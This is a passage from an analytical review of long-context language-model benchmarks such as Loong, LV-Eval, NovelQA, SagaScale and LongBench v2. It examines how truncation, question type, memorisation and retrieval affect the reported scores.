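The spotlight scores are evidence against this interpretation. In that task the answer always lies in one document, so a longer input adds text to search but no evidence to combine. GPT-4o scored 85.7 on the shortest set and 86.8 on the next one. If its ability to use text had declined between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, this score should have fallen too.

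Clustering gets harder in another way, because a longer input may contain more companies or court cases to group. Clustering scores for GPT-4o and Gemini both fell by about 10 points between the first two sets. On the longest set, neither model grouped everything correctly on any question. Truncation could explain this for GPT-4o but not for Gemini, which received the full text.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores are the clearest sign of a model failing to use text it was given. On chain-of-reasoning questions, it scored 68.6, 46.1 and 26.0 on the first three sets, while Gemini scored 70.6, 64.9 and 58.4. Gemini's lead grew from 2 points on the shortest inputs to 32 on inputs of 100,000 to 200,000 tokens. Both models answered the same questions, so harder questions can't explain why the gap grew.

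Truncation is also unlikely to explain the 32-point gap. Inputs in the third set average 138,900 tokens, well within Claude's 200,000-token window. Wang and colleagues counted these tokens with OpenAI's software, and Claude may divide the same text into more tokens. Some of the longest inputs may therefore have lost a document, but that could hardly account for so large a gap.

### LV-Eval separates truncation from reading

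LV-Eval is better suited to this problem because its questions stay the same at every length. Yuan and colleagues published a score for each dataset. The table gives the average of these scores for the six English datasets and for the five Chinese ones. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B both have a 128,000-token window. Llama-3-8B-1M is a small model whose window the company Gradient extended to more than a million tokens.

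| Model and language | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-70B, English words | 44.8 | 44.8 | 42.6 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Chinese characters | 29.2 | 27.9 | 23.9 | 9.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, English words | 42.9 | 41.6 | 39.9 | 32.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Chinese characters | 41.7 | 38.8 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 25.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-1M, English words | 28.8 | 25.8 | 25.0 | 23.6 | 16.8 |
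| Llama-3-8B-1M, Chinese characters | 15.1 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 6.4 |

Across all 11 datasets, Llama-3.1-70B's average score falls from 34.1 at the 64,000 level to 22.6 at the 128,000 level. Yuan and colleagues note that this happens even though the model is supposed to handle 128,000 tokens. For English, that comparison mixes up words and tokens, because the level is counted in words. The English inputs at the 128,000 level are 145,000 to 172,000 tokens long, so only 75% to 88% of the text fits in the model's window.

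Yuan and colleagues calculated a ceiling for scores on truncated inputs. By the same reasoning, Llama's English score should then fall from 42.6 to between 32 and 38, and it fell to 33.5. At 256,000 words, the predicted score was 16 to 19 and the actual score was 21.7. The extra points may have come from guesses and partial matches. Truncation is therefore enough to explain the fall in the English score after 64,000 words. Llama's score fell by only about two points before that, when the whole input fitted.

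Qwen's results support this explanation. Between the 64,000 and 128,000 levels, its English score fell by seven points while its Chinese score hardly changed, probably because 128,000 Chinese characters fit into its context window and 128,000 English words do not. Its Chinese score fell only at the next level, where the Chinese inputs were probably too long for the window too.

Truncation alone can't explain the fall in Llama's Chinese scores. Its average dropped from 23.9 to 9.5 between the same two levels, and its score on cmrc, the single-hop questions about Chinese Wikipedia articles, dropped from 50.7 to 5.3. To cause a fall of that size, truncation would have had to remove about nine tenths of the input, which would require around ten tokens per character, far too many. Llama must have had most of the evidence and still failed to answer. The scores don't show how it failed. It may have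 overlooked the evidence or produced answers that the scoring rule could not match, such as answers in English.

Llama-3-8B-1M is the simplest test case because even the longest inputs fit into its window. As the inputs grew longer, its average score over all the datasets fell from 22.6 to 12.1, and its score on LooGLE's short-dependency questions fell from 39.5 to 8.4. The questions and evidence stayed the same and no text was cut off, so the added text must have caused the fall.

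This model is weak by current standards, and a context window extended after the original training may work less well than one built in from the start. Its results still show that a model can accept a long input without being able to use it. At 256,000 words, it scored lower in English than the two larger models, even though they received less than half of the text.

### Windows and long-input tests in late 2026

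Leading models can now take in almost all of these benchmarks' inputs without truncation. According to OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra*, that model has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. LV-Eval's longest input, at 387,406 words, would be about 520,000 tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra to replace the model.

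Anthropic's models have context windows of about the same size. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a million tokens, and CometAPI's *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1* lists the same for version 5.1, released in September 2026.

Long tasks can exceed even these windows, but developers no longer have to discard the excess text. OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, used to summarize its earlier work when the window filled. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave Codex a new way to keep earlier material and retrieve it later.

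Developers often test long inputs with two artificial tasks. One is multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR). The model is given a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as eight requests for a poem about the same animal, and has to reproduce the answer to a particular one, such as the third. This is harder than Kamradt's needle test because the wrong answers closely resemble the right one.

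Scores on the eight-request version with inputs of about a million tokens rose sharply during 2026. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, reports GPT-6 Astra's score. AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context* lists scores that Anthropic published for earlier models, and the software company CodingFleet adds two more.

| Model | Score (%) | Reported by |
|---|---:|---|
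| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | Willison |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3 | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0 | CodingFleet |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.1 | AI Insight Log |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6 | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2 | CodingFleet |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.9 | AI Insight Log |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | AI Insight Log |

CodingFleet and AI Insight Log report slightly different scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so small differences in this table mean little. Newer versions did not always score higher, as Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as the version before it.

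Some of these models did much better on shorter inputs. CodingFleet reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens but only 26.3% at a million. GPT-6 Astra's score hardly fell, from 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens to 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. Longer inputs no longer make this kind of search much harder for the best models.

The other task, GraphWalks, requires more steps. The input is a long list of connections between points in a network. In one version, the model must find every point reachable from a given point in a certain number of steps. In a simpler version, called Parents, it only has to find the points that lead directly to a given one.

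Agentpedia reports results from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5. The scores are F1 values calculated from the list of points the model returns.

| Model | Several steps, 256,000 tokens | Several steps, 1 million tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 |

Both models lost more than 10 points even though the longer inputs fit in their context windows. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the Parents version, so it could still find individual connections reliably. It had difficulty following a chain of connections, where missing one can keep it from finding any of the points beyond it.

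This resembles the results on Loong, where spotlight scores fell much less than clustering scores as long as the text fitted in the context window. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored much lower at a million tokens on CorpusQA, whose questions require facts from every document. A high MRCR score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can combine facts from a million tokens of text.

Neither MRCR nor GraphWalks requires a model to follow an argument or interpret a character's behavior. Other tests use more realistic material. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, now regularly tests how well models reason over long medical texts.

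## Which question types the benchmarks share and what makes a question hard

As Loong's inputs got longer, scores fell less on spotlight questions than on clustering questions, so the effect of length depends on the type of question. But question types are hard to compare across the six benchmarks because each benchmark sorts its questions differently. The table counts the questions under four common types and gives a benchmark's own label in quotation marks where it differs.

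| Benchmark | Summarisation task | Single-hop | Multi-hop | Multi-document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | None | Some, not labeled | Some, not labeled | None |
| QuALITY | None | Some, not labeled | Some, not labeled | None |
| LooGLE | 516 papers | 4,831 ("short dependency") | 1,101 ("long dependency") | None |
| LV-Eval | None | 596 | 735 | At least 300 of the multi-hop questions |
| NovelQA | None | 1,498, of which 512 are "detail" | 807 | None |
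| Loong | None | 250 ("spotlight locating") | 1,350 (three other tasks) | The same 1,350 |

### One label for different work

LV-Eval and NovelQA both use the label "multi-hop", but for questions that require different kinds of work. To answer LV-Eval's question about when the director of *Nallavan Vazhvan* died, a model must find the director's name and then that person's date of death. In NovelQA, more than half of the multi-hop questions ask for a count, such as how many times Kitty has kissed Walter in *The Painted Veil*. The model can find the kisses in any order, because finding one doesn't depend on having found another. LV-Eval also applies the label to questions from LooGLE's "multiple information retrieval" type, which ask for a list of separate facts.

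Benchmarks also give similar tasks different names. LooGLE's "timeline reordering" and some of Loong's "chain of reasoning" questions both require a model to put dated facts in order, but Loong classifies ordering companies by their cash holdings as "comparison". Multi-hop scores are therefore hard to compare across benchmarks.

### Describing a question by four properties

The next table describes one real question from each benchmark in plainer terms: how many pieces of evidence it needs, how far apart they are, how many documents they are in, and whether the reader must find, count, order, compare, group or summarize them.

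| Question | Pieces of evidence | Distance | Documents | What to do |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| NarrativeQA: Which injury kills Jacob in *Jacob's Ladder*? | 2 | From early in the script to the end | 1 | Find both and connect them |
| QuALITY: How does Meredith feel about the rest of the crew? | Probably several | Not recorded | 1 | Find, then infer |
| LooGLE: How much did Barcelona's population grow between the end of the 19th century and 1970? | 2 | More than 7,000 words | 1 | Compare, by subtracting |
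| LV-Eval: When did the director of *Nallavan Vazhvan* die? | 2 | 15 passages | 2 | Find one, then use it to find the other |
| NovelQA: How many times has Kitty kissed Walter? | One per kiss | Anywhere in the novel | 1 | Count |
| Loong: Which companies have fewer than 10 million shares, and which have more? | 3 | In separate reports | 3 | Group |

The LooGLE and LV-Eval questions each need two pieces of evidence, but a model can look for the two population figures in either order. The NovelQA question requires reading beyond the passages that contain the evidence, because the model has to check the rest of the novel for kisses it may have missed.

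The description has no good entry for interpretation, which accounts for most of the difficulty in the QuALITY question. It also leaves out misleading passages and differences in wording, such as the director's abbreviated first name in LV-Eval's question. *LongCrafter* (2026), a method for generating long-text tasks, includes a rating for how easily a reader could confuse other passages with the evidence.

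### Evidence that is hard to find and evidence that is plentiful

In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers group very different tasks together just because their inputs are long. They propose measuring difficulty by dispersion, which is how hard it is to find the necessary information, and scope, which is how much of it there is.

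Their example is the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's population has small scope and low dispersion, because one easily found figure answers it. Counting the syllables in the article has large scope, since every word matters, but low dispersion, since no word is hard to find. Asking whether the mayor was elected before Hurricane Sandy hit the city raises dispersion, because the reader needs facts from at least two places. Asking what makes the city prominent in the world is high on both.

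According to Goldman and colleagues, dispersion is how hard information is to find, and it increases when the wording is obscure, when irrelevant text separates the parts of the information, or when the information occurs in fewer places. By the last criterion, LooGLE's summarisation task is easier than its long inputs suggest, because scientific papers repeat their main points.

Goldman and colleagues conclude that most long-text tests are demanding on one measure, but few are demanding on both. CorpusQA, a later benchmark, comes closer to being demanding on both because many of its questions need a figure from every document in a large collection.

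They based their conclusion on their own judgment of each test, not on experiments, and some of those judgments are doubtful. For example, they list NarrativeQA among single-hop tests whose answers are relatively accessible, but Mou and colleagues' best search program usually failed to find a passage in NarrativeQA's books that contained a reference answer.

### PredicateLongBench: changing the task and keeping the length

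Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, tested such differences by experiment. Their benchmark, PredicateLongBench, gives a model a list of random letter strings totaling about 128,000 tokens and asks for five consecutive "words" that meet a condition. The task requires no understanding of a text, and a short computer program could solve it. This design lets researchers change one feature of the task while keeping the input the same length.

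In the simpler version, each of the five words must contain certain letters, so the model can check the words one by one. In the other version, the five words must be in alphabetical order, so the model has to compare neighboring words. With ordinary words, "apple, dog, house, lamp, tree" would be correct, and "apple, house, dog, lamp, tree" would be a near miss because "dog" and "house" are swapped.

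The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 lists per task, with each closed model at its high reasoning setting.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Words containing certain letters** | | | | |
| Find a matching run of five | 87 | 95 | 93 | 76 |
| Find all matching runs (there is still only one) | 99 | 93 | 59 | 73 |
| The same, with many partial matches added | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
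| **Words in alphabetical order** | | | | |
| Find a run of five | 97 | 62 | 43 | 8 |
| Find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Find a run of five, with eight near misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The same, with the near misses next to the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 | 2 |

Opus's score of 87 understates its ability, because all its failures on that task were refusals to answer. Finding the longest run was much harder than finding a run of five, because the model had to rule out longer runs everywhere else in the list. NovelQA's counting questions require a similarly exhaustive search.

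Token counts were also a poor guide to how much there was to search. The usual list for the alphabetical task has about 26,000 words in 128,000 tokens. When Jain and Velingker used shorter words to fit 60,000 into the same number of tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%.

That 92% is for the same task on which GPT-5.4 scores 62% in the table. Models in the table could write at most 16,000 tokens, including their reasoning, while the 92% comes from a test with a limit of 128,000. Hitting the limit was the main cause of failure across models, so the limit partly explains many of the low scores. GPT-5.4 still scored lower on the harder tasks at every limit tested.

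The near-miss results are the most striking but are hard to interpret. Jain and Velingker conclude that near misses are difficult because they are scattered through a long input, but in their test on word lists taken from real documents, scattered near misses did far less harm. Opus fell from 61% to 49%, GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%, and Gemini rose from 6% to 11%.

Placing the near misses next to the answer raised these scores to 93%, 68% and 56%, well above the scores without any near misses. A cluster of nearly sorted words probably helps the model locate the answer, which would make the task easier than the original.

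It is also unclear why adding eight near misses to a random list lowers Opus's score so much, from 97% to 1%. Five words can be ordered in 120 ways, and two of those are near misses of this kind, so a random list of 26,000 words already contains about 430 by chance (26,000 × 2 / 120).

### Smaller effects in real questions

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, looked for similar effects in 6,550 existing questions from 17 sources, including some from LV-Eval and Loong. They turned Goldman and colleagues' two ideas into numbers:

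scope = evidence tokens / all tokens in the input

dispersion = other tokens between the first and last pieces of evidence / all other tokens in the input

Suppose an input of 100,000 tokens contains two relevant passages of 100 tokens each, with 49,900 tokens between them. Its scope is 200 / 100,000, or 0.2%, and its dispersion is 49,900 / 99,800, or 0.5. This definition of dispersion covers only distance, not obscure wording.

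They also measured reasoning depth, the longest series of steps in which each step needs the result of an earlier one. To decide which of two films came out first, a reader looks up both years and then compares them. The depth is two, because the lookups don't depend on each other. Adding more films to the comparison adds lookups without increasing the depth.

Four models answered the questions, and a statistical model estimated the effect of each property with the others held constant. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile within a source was associated with a score 2.1 points lower for scope, 1.7 for length, 1.6 for depth and 1.1 for dispersion. These differences are small, though Qin and colleagues describe the relationships as strong.

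The effects of these properties seem to add up. Scores were 5.4 points below average on questions that were above their source's median on all three properties but extreme on none. Length also lowered scores more when the evidence was widely spread (2.0 points) than when it was close together (1.1 points).

A question's source predicted its difficulty much better than its length and the three properties did. Knowing only the source reduced a standard measure of prediction error by 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for length alone and 0.7% for length and the three properties together. The sources differ in subject, answer format, marking and the work they require, so this result can't show which of those differences matters most.

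How Qin and colleagues selected questions may also have hidden some of the effect. Where a source did not mark its evidence, they kept a question only if a model could answer it correctly three times from the extracted evidence. This removed questions that remain hard after a reader has found everything relevant, where depth should matter most. The depth figures are also imprecise, since the two models that estimated them agreed exactly on only 65.6% of the questions.

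Experiments that change one property at a time could separate these causes better. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes a test that combines different lengths, evidence positions, and kinds of distractor and reasoning, but its inputs are only 4,000 to 32,000 tokens long.

### LongBench v2: type and length as predictors

*LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024) offers another check because it reports scores by both task type and length. It has 503 multiple-choice questions on texts of 8,000 to 2 million words. The question writers, who were students or graduates of leading universities, used documents they had read themselves. They had to avoid simple lookups and questions that require counting large numbers, so the benchmark barely tests the counting that is so difficult in NovelQA.

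Experts answered 53.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. They could search the documents and could give up after 15 minutes. The team sent a question back for revision if an expert answered it correctly within three minutes or if three test models all got it right. The human score therefore measures quick work on questions selected for difficulty, and careful readers with more time would probably do better.

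Models have since passed that score. The official *LongBench v2* leaderboard, whose newest models date from July 2025, ranks Gemini 2.5 Pro first at 63.3%. In November 2026, Belcak and colleagues reported 70.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 68.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 when the models received the whole input.

The next table shows accuracy by length. The scores for GLM-5.1, Qwen3.5 and the Korean model A.X K2 come from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

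| | Under 32,000 words (%) | 32,000 to 128,000 (%) | Over 128,000 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2 | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 70.6 | 59.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.2 | 65.1 | 59.3 |
| A.X K2 | 67.2 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| People | 47.2 | 59.1 | 53.7 |

Text length only weakly predicts difficulty here. Gemini scored highest on the longest texts, and people scored lowest on the shortest. A.X K2's scores fall with length, but it could take in only 200,000 tokens, so it received only part of many texts in the longest group. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing one model's scores across the groups, because each group contains a different mix of tasks.

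The categories show larger differences.

| Category | Questions | Median length in words | People (%) | A.X K2 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One document | 175 | 51,000 | 55 | 62.3 |
| Several documents | 125 | 34,000 | 36 | 60.8 |
| Learning a skill from the text | 81 | 71,000 | 63 | 71.6 |
| Long conversations | 39 | 25,000 | 79 | 74.4 |
| Computer code | 50 | 167,000 | 44 | 54.0 |
| Tables and networks of facts | 33 | 49,000 | 73 | 42.4 |

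A.X K2's scores span 32 points across the categories and 9 across the length groups. Because the groups are small, chance alone would typically produce a span of about 16 points across the categories and 7 across the length groups. The type of task therefore seems to matter, while the effect of length is barely distinguishable from chance.

The single documents have almost the same median length as the tables and networks of facts, yet A.X K2 scored 20 points lower on the tables and networks, while people scored 18 points higher. A person can search a table for the right row and read across it, while a model has to keep track of rows and columns in one long sequence of tokens. Questions about several documents were the hardest for people, but A.X K2 did almost as well on them as on single documents. The 15-minute limit probably doesn't explain why people found these questions hard, since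 they spent a median of only 6.1 minutes on them, the shortest of any category.

Long texts may also contain very little relevant evidence. One question in the category on learning a skill requires translating a sentence in Kalamang, a small Indonesian language, using a grammar of about a million characters. In the run that Belcak and colleagues describe, the model searched for a word from the sentence, then read a 36-line passage around it, followed by more grammar and examples.

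The category scores are only rough guides, because a modest change in the questions can change them a lot. When Baek and colleagues left out the 87 questions that contained Chinese characters, A.X K2's score on computer code fell from 54.0% to 40.0%, although its overall score rose from 62.2% to 63.9%.

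## Whether models can answer from memory or from retrieved passages

A hard question is a poor test of reading a long text if a model can answer it without reading the whole text. The model may answer from memory when the text is a famous book from its training data, or from the few relevant passages that a search program finds.

### What models remember of novels

Wang and colleagues asked four models the NovelQA questions without supplying the books. The table compares these closed-book scores with the models' main scores. The last column gives an estimate, based on the generative scores, of how often a model with the book correctly answered questions it couldn't answer from memory. For GPT-4, this is (46.9 − 34.3) / (100 − 34.3), or 19%.

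| Model | Multiple choice, with book (%) | Multiple choice, no book (%) | Generative, with book (%) | Generative, no book (%) | Gain from the book (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 46.9 | 34.3 | 19 |
| Claude 2.1 | 66.8 | 51.8 | 46.0 | 22.4 | 30 |
| InternLM2-20b | 49.2 | 33.1 | 32.4 | 15.5 | 20 |
| InternLM2-7b | 43.5 | 33.6 | 30.9 | 14.1 | 20 |

GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 had almost the same generative scores with the books, but without them GPT-4 still reached 73% of that score and Claude only 49%. Claude apparently benefited more from the text, although truncation put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. The estimate also assumes that a model given a whole novel can still produce every answer it could have given from memory, which may not be true. The paper's appendix lists slightly different drops from those calculated from the scores, such as 13.6 points instead of 12.6 for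 GPT-4's generative answers.

Some of the closed-book answers are probably guesses. A model that always answers "once" when asked how often something happened will sometimes be right. But random guessing would score only 25% on the multiple-choice questions, so GPT-4 must have learned a good deal about the books in training or ruled out implausible options.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models remember main events better than small details because films, reviews and fan fiction retell only the main events. If so, closed-book scores should be much lower on NovelQA's detail questions, but the paper doesn't break these scores down by question type.

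Memory can also cause wrong answers. *Speak, Memory* (2023) tested whether ChatGPT and GPT-4 could fill in character names removed from passages of books. When they got a name wrong, they were more likely to give one from a book they had memorized than from one they had not, with odds of about 1.34 to 1 for ChatGPT and 1.37 to 1 for GPT-4. A model reading an obscure novel may therefore mix in names from a famous one.

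### A famous novel and an obscure one

*Long-Span Question-Answering* (Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2024) compared question answering on Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* and on *The Wild Huntress*, a little-known novel by Mayne Reid. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote roughly 1,000 questions on each novel and judged the answers with access to the whole book.

| What the model received | Model | *Les Misérables* (%) | *The Wild Huntress* (%) |
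|---|---|---:|---:|
| No text | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.7 | 27.3 |
| Up to 4,000 tokens of retrieved passages | Claude 3 | 85.6 | 72.2 |
| Up to 4,000 tokens of retrieved passages | GPT-4 Turbo | 84.6 | 72.1 |
| Whole book | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.2 | 90.0 |

Having the whole book raised Gemini's accuracy by 63 points on the obscure novel but by less than five on the famous one, *Les Misérables*. Gemini may have graded its own answers too leniently, but it graded answers about both novels in the same way, so leniency is unlikely to explain the difference. The questions about *Les Misérables* hardly distinguish a model that has the book from one that doesn't.

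Bohnet and colleagues also used 500 questions from NarrativeQA. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus answered them without any text and again with retrieved passages, and Gemini also answered from the full book or script. A model judge compared the answers in pairs. The team then used the Bradley-Terry model, a method that also serves to rate chess players, to calculate a strength γ for each system from its wins and losses:

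P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

On *Les Misérables*, for example, Gemini had a strength of 3.47 with the whole book and 0.82 with retrieved passages. The formula predicts that its whole-book answer would be better in 81% of comparisons (3.47 / (3.47 + 0.82)).

On NarrativeQA, models given no text ranked near the bottom, those given retrieved passages ranked mostly in the middle, and Gemini, given the full text, ranked first. This shows that reading helped, but a ranking doesn't measure how many questions a model could answer from memory. The judge also favored detailed answers, which helped Claude. The LiteraryQA results give a better idea of the size of the effect, since models given only a book's title scored just 1.6 to 1.9 out of 5.

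### Four defenses against memory

| Defense | Benchmarks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recent texts | LooGLE, Loong | Newer models may have trained on them |
| Replaced keywords | LV-Eval | People have to check every change |
| Withheld answers | QuALITY, NovelQA | A model may still know the book |
| Removing questions that models answer without the text | SagaScale | The result depends on which models do the filtering |

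Using recent texts is the simplest way to keep models from answering from memory, but it is the first to stop working, because models trained in 2026 may have the documents from both LooGLE and Loong in their training data.

Replacing keywords keeps working for longer, and in LV-Eval it cut the scores two models got without the text by more than half. But it would take far more work in a novel, where a character's name can appear on almost every page and many later events depend on earlier ones.

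Keeping a benchmark's answers private makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but it doesn't change what the model already knows about a book. NovelQA's answers were kept private, yet GPT-4 scored 34.3% on it from memory.

### SagaScale: 103 novels and a filter for known answers

The most thorough use of filtering is in *SagaScale*, which researchers at Tsinghua University, Tencent and Peking University published in January 2026. It has 77 English novels averaging more than 250,000 tokens and 26 Chinese novels averaging more than 320,000. The longest, *Les Misérables*, has about 808,000 tokens.

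The team chose only novels with an informative page on Wikipedia or its Chinese counterpart, Baidu Baike. They used these pages to write questions, but models taking the test receive only the novel.

1. A language model kept the parts of each page that summarized the plot or characters.
2. It broke each part into summaries of one or two sentences, and a search program found three matching passages in the novel for each summary.
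3. DeepSeek-R1 read the page and the passages, then wrote multi-hop questions with short answers.
4. GPT-4o searched the web for each answer, and the team kept only questions whose answers it could confirm.
5. The team removed questions whose keywords had very few Google results compared with others about the same book. One of these asked which direction travelers must take between two places in *The Roots of the Mountains*.
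6. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to answer every question without the book. The team removed a question if any of them got it right.

The process cut 11,584 questions to 1,124, mostly in the last step. About 8% of the English questions remained, compared with 13% of the Chinese ones. One remaining question asks what event allows Toad to escape after he confesses to the engine driver, and the answer is "passing through a tunnel". The scene is from *The Wind in the Willows*, although the paper labels it *Oliver Twist*.

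These questions draw on summaries, as NarrativeQA's do, but DeepSeek-R1 also received passages from the novel. The team checked 100 of the final questions by hand and found that all were answerable from the book and 95 were fully correct.

Closed-book scores ranged from 3.8% for GPT-4.1 mini to 11.7% for o1, which was not one of the four models used for filtering. These scores are far below GPT-4's closed-book results on NovelQA, so the filter worked for models of that period.

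### How the filter biases the questions

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.4% in the closed-book test, even though it had failed all of these questions during filtering. A model can miss a question once and answer it correctly the next time, so a single attempt doesn't reliably show whether it can answer from memory. The models used for filtering scored about as well as the others on average, so there is little sign that the filter put them at a disadvantage in this test.

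Newer models may answer more of the questions from memory. Step 4 kept only questions whose answers GPT-4o could confirm online, and a later model may have learned those answers in training. The low closed-book scores therefore apply only to the models tested, and testers need to repeat the closed-book test with each new model.

The filter also seems to keep more questions about less familiar books. Charlotte Brontë's *Jane Eyre* has one question left, while *Villette*, a less famous Brontë novel of similar length, has 21. Some of this difference may come from how many questions DeepSeek-R1 wrote about each book. But this kind of filter will remove questions about well-known scenes first, so a model's score is a weaker measure of how well it reads the central events of a famous novel.

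Filtering out questions that a model can answer from memory can also raise the share of faulty questions, because a model is unlikely to reproduce a wrong reference answer. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 questions have wrong reference answers. A filter that removes 90% of the 9,900 good questions leaves 990 of them but may leave all 100 faulty ones, raising the share of faulty questions from 1% to about 9%. SagaScale limited this effect by checking answers on the web before filtering the questions.

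Memory could help even a model that scores zero on a closed-book test. The model may know who the characters are and roughly what happens to them, but not the detail a question asks for. This knowledge could help it understand a passage or choose what to search for.

### Retrieval on LooGLE and Loong

If a model can answer a question from a few retrieved passages, the question does not require reading the whole text. In the Loong paper, Wang and colleagues report that retrieval lowered their models' scores, and they take this as a sign that Loong tests comprehensive understanding of long texts. But a weak search program would also lower scores on questions that need only one paragraph.

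The LooGLE results show how much the retrieval program matters. Li and colleagues gave models either a document, truncated where necessary, or passages that the retrieval program LlamaIndex had selected from it. The table shows accuracy on the long-dependency questions.

| Model | Document (%) | Retrieved passages (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT4-32k | 54.1 | 28.3 |
| GPT3.5-turbo-16k | 45.0 | 33.2 |
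| GPT4-8k | 42.1 | 26.3 |

All three models did worse with retrieval, and GPT-4 fell below the weaker GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues suggest that when the passages lacked enough context, the GPT models wrote longer answers that sometimes included invented facts.

For this test, the team replaced LlamaIndex's usual method of measuring similarity in meaning with a weaker one. LlamaIndex's default language model, the older text-davinci-003, scored 33.2% with the weaker method and 37.6% with the usual one, nine points above GPT4-32k. On short-dependency questions, it scored 59.6%, compared with 54.0% for GPT4-8k with a truncated document.

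Retrieval evidently works better when the evidence is in one place, but these results can't show how much of a document the long-dependency questions need. Giving models only the evidence the question writers marked would have been a better test, because it would have removed search errors.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Qwen2-72B on Loong with 5, 10, 30 or 50 retrieved passages. They used two programs that measure similarity in meaning. The table shows average scores out of 100 with one of them, BGE.

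| What the model received | GPT-4o, all tasks | GPT-4o, spotlight locating | Qwen2-72B, all tasks | Qwen2-72B, spotlight locating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole input, or as much as fitted | 53.5 | 74.0 | 43.3 | 54.2 |
| 5 passages | 34.0 | 63.3 | 34.2 | 62.0 |
| 10 passages | 38.7 | 68.3 | 37.5 | 69.2 |
| 30 passages | 45.7 | 64.8 | 40.9 | 58.6 |
| 50 passages | 46.5 | 63.3 | 40.5 | 56.9 |

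No retrieval setting improved either model's overall score, but retrieval helped Qwen with spotlight locating, where the evidence lies in one document. It also helped GPT-4o with this task on the longest inputs, which did not fit in its context window. On those inputs, its score rose from 36.8 to as much as 58.0 with the other similarity program.

The low scores with five or ten passages are unsurprising, because an average Loong input has 11 documents and ten passages can't include something from each. Even 50 passages covered every document in at most 64% of the financial questions. If any of the remaining questions required a figure from every report, the model could not have answered them fully from the passages it received.

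The paper also gives no unit for its passage length of 1,024. If the unit is tokens, 50 passages hold 51,200 tokens, more than any input in the shortest set. The search could then have returned the whole text, yet GPT-4o's score on that set still fell from 70.4 to 50.6, which suggests that splitting and reordering the documents caused much of the drop. If the unit is characters, even 50 passages hold only a small part of most inputs. Neither reading supports the conclusion that retrieval failed because the questions need every part of the text.

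### Whole novels compared with one search or several

SagaScale distinguishes a single search from repeated searches. In a single search, a program finds the three 512-token passages closest in meaning to the question. In repeated searches, the model can write up to eight search requests, adjusting them based on earlier results.

The table includes only questions about books that fit in each model's context window. Models with smaller windows answered fewer questions, so the rows are not directly comparable. The table shows six of the 14 model settings tested, and the average includes settings not shown. The last column gives the share of whole-book answers that the scoring program could not read because they were not in the required format.

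| Model | One search (%) | Repeated search (%) | Whole book (%) | Unreadable answers (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 49.5 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7 | 58.1 | 72.1 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 53.8 | 63.1 | 53.8 | 26.7 |
| o1 | 55.6 | 64.4 | 51.7 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8 | 50.1 | 49.6 | 2.2 |
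| Average of all 14 settings | 51.5 | 58.0 | 62.4 | |

On average, models scored 10.9 points higher with the whole book than with one search, and 4.4 points higher than with repeated search. These averages probably understate the value of the whole text, because o1's low score came largely from formatting. About 75% of its readable answers were correct (51.7 / 68.9). Gemini 2.5 Pro, which followed the format, scored 19 points higher with the whole book than with repeated search.

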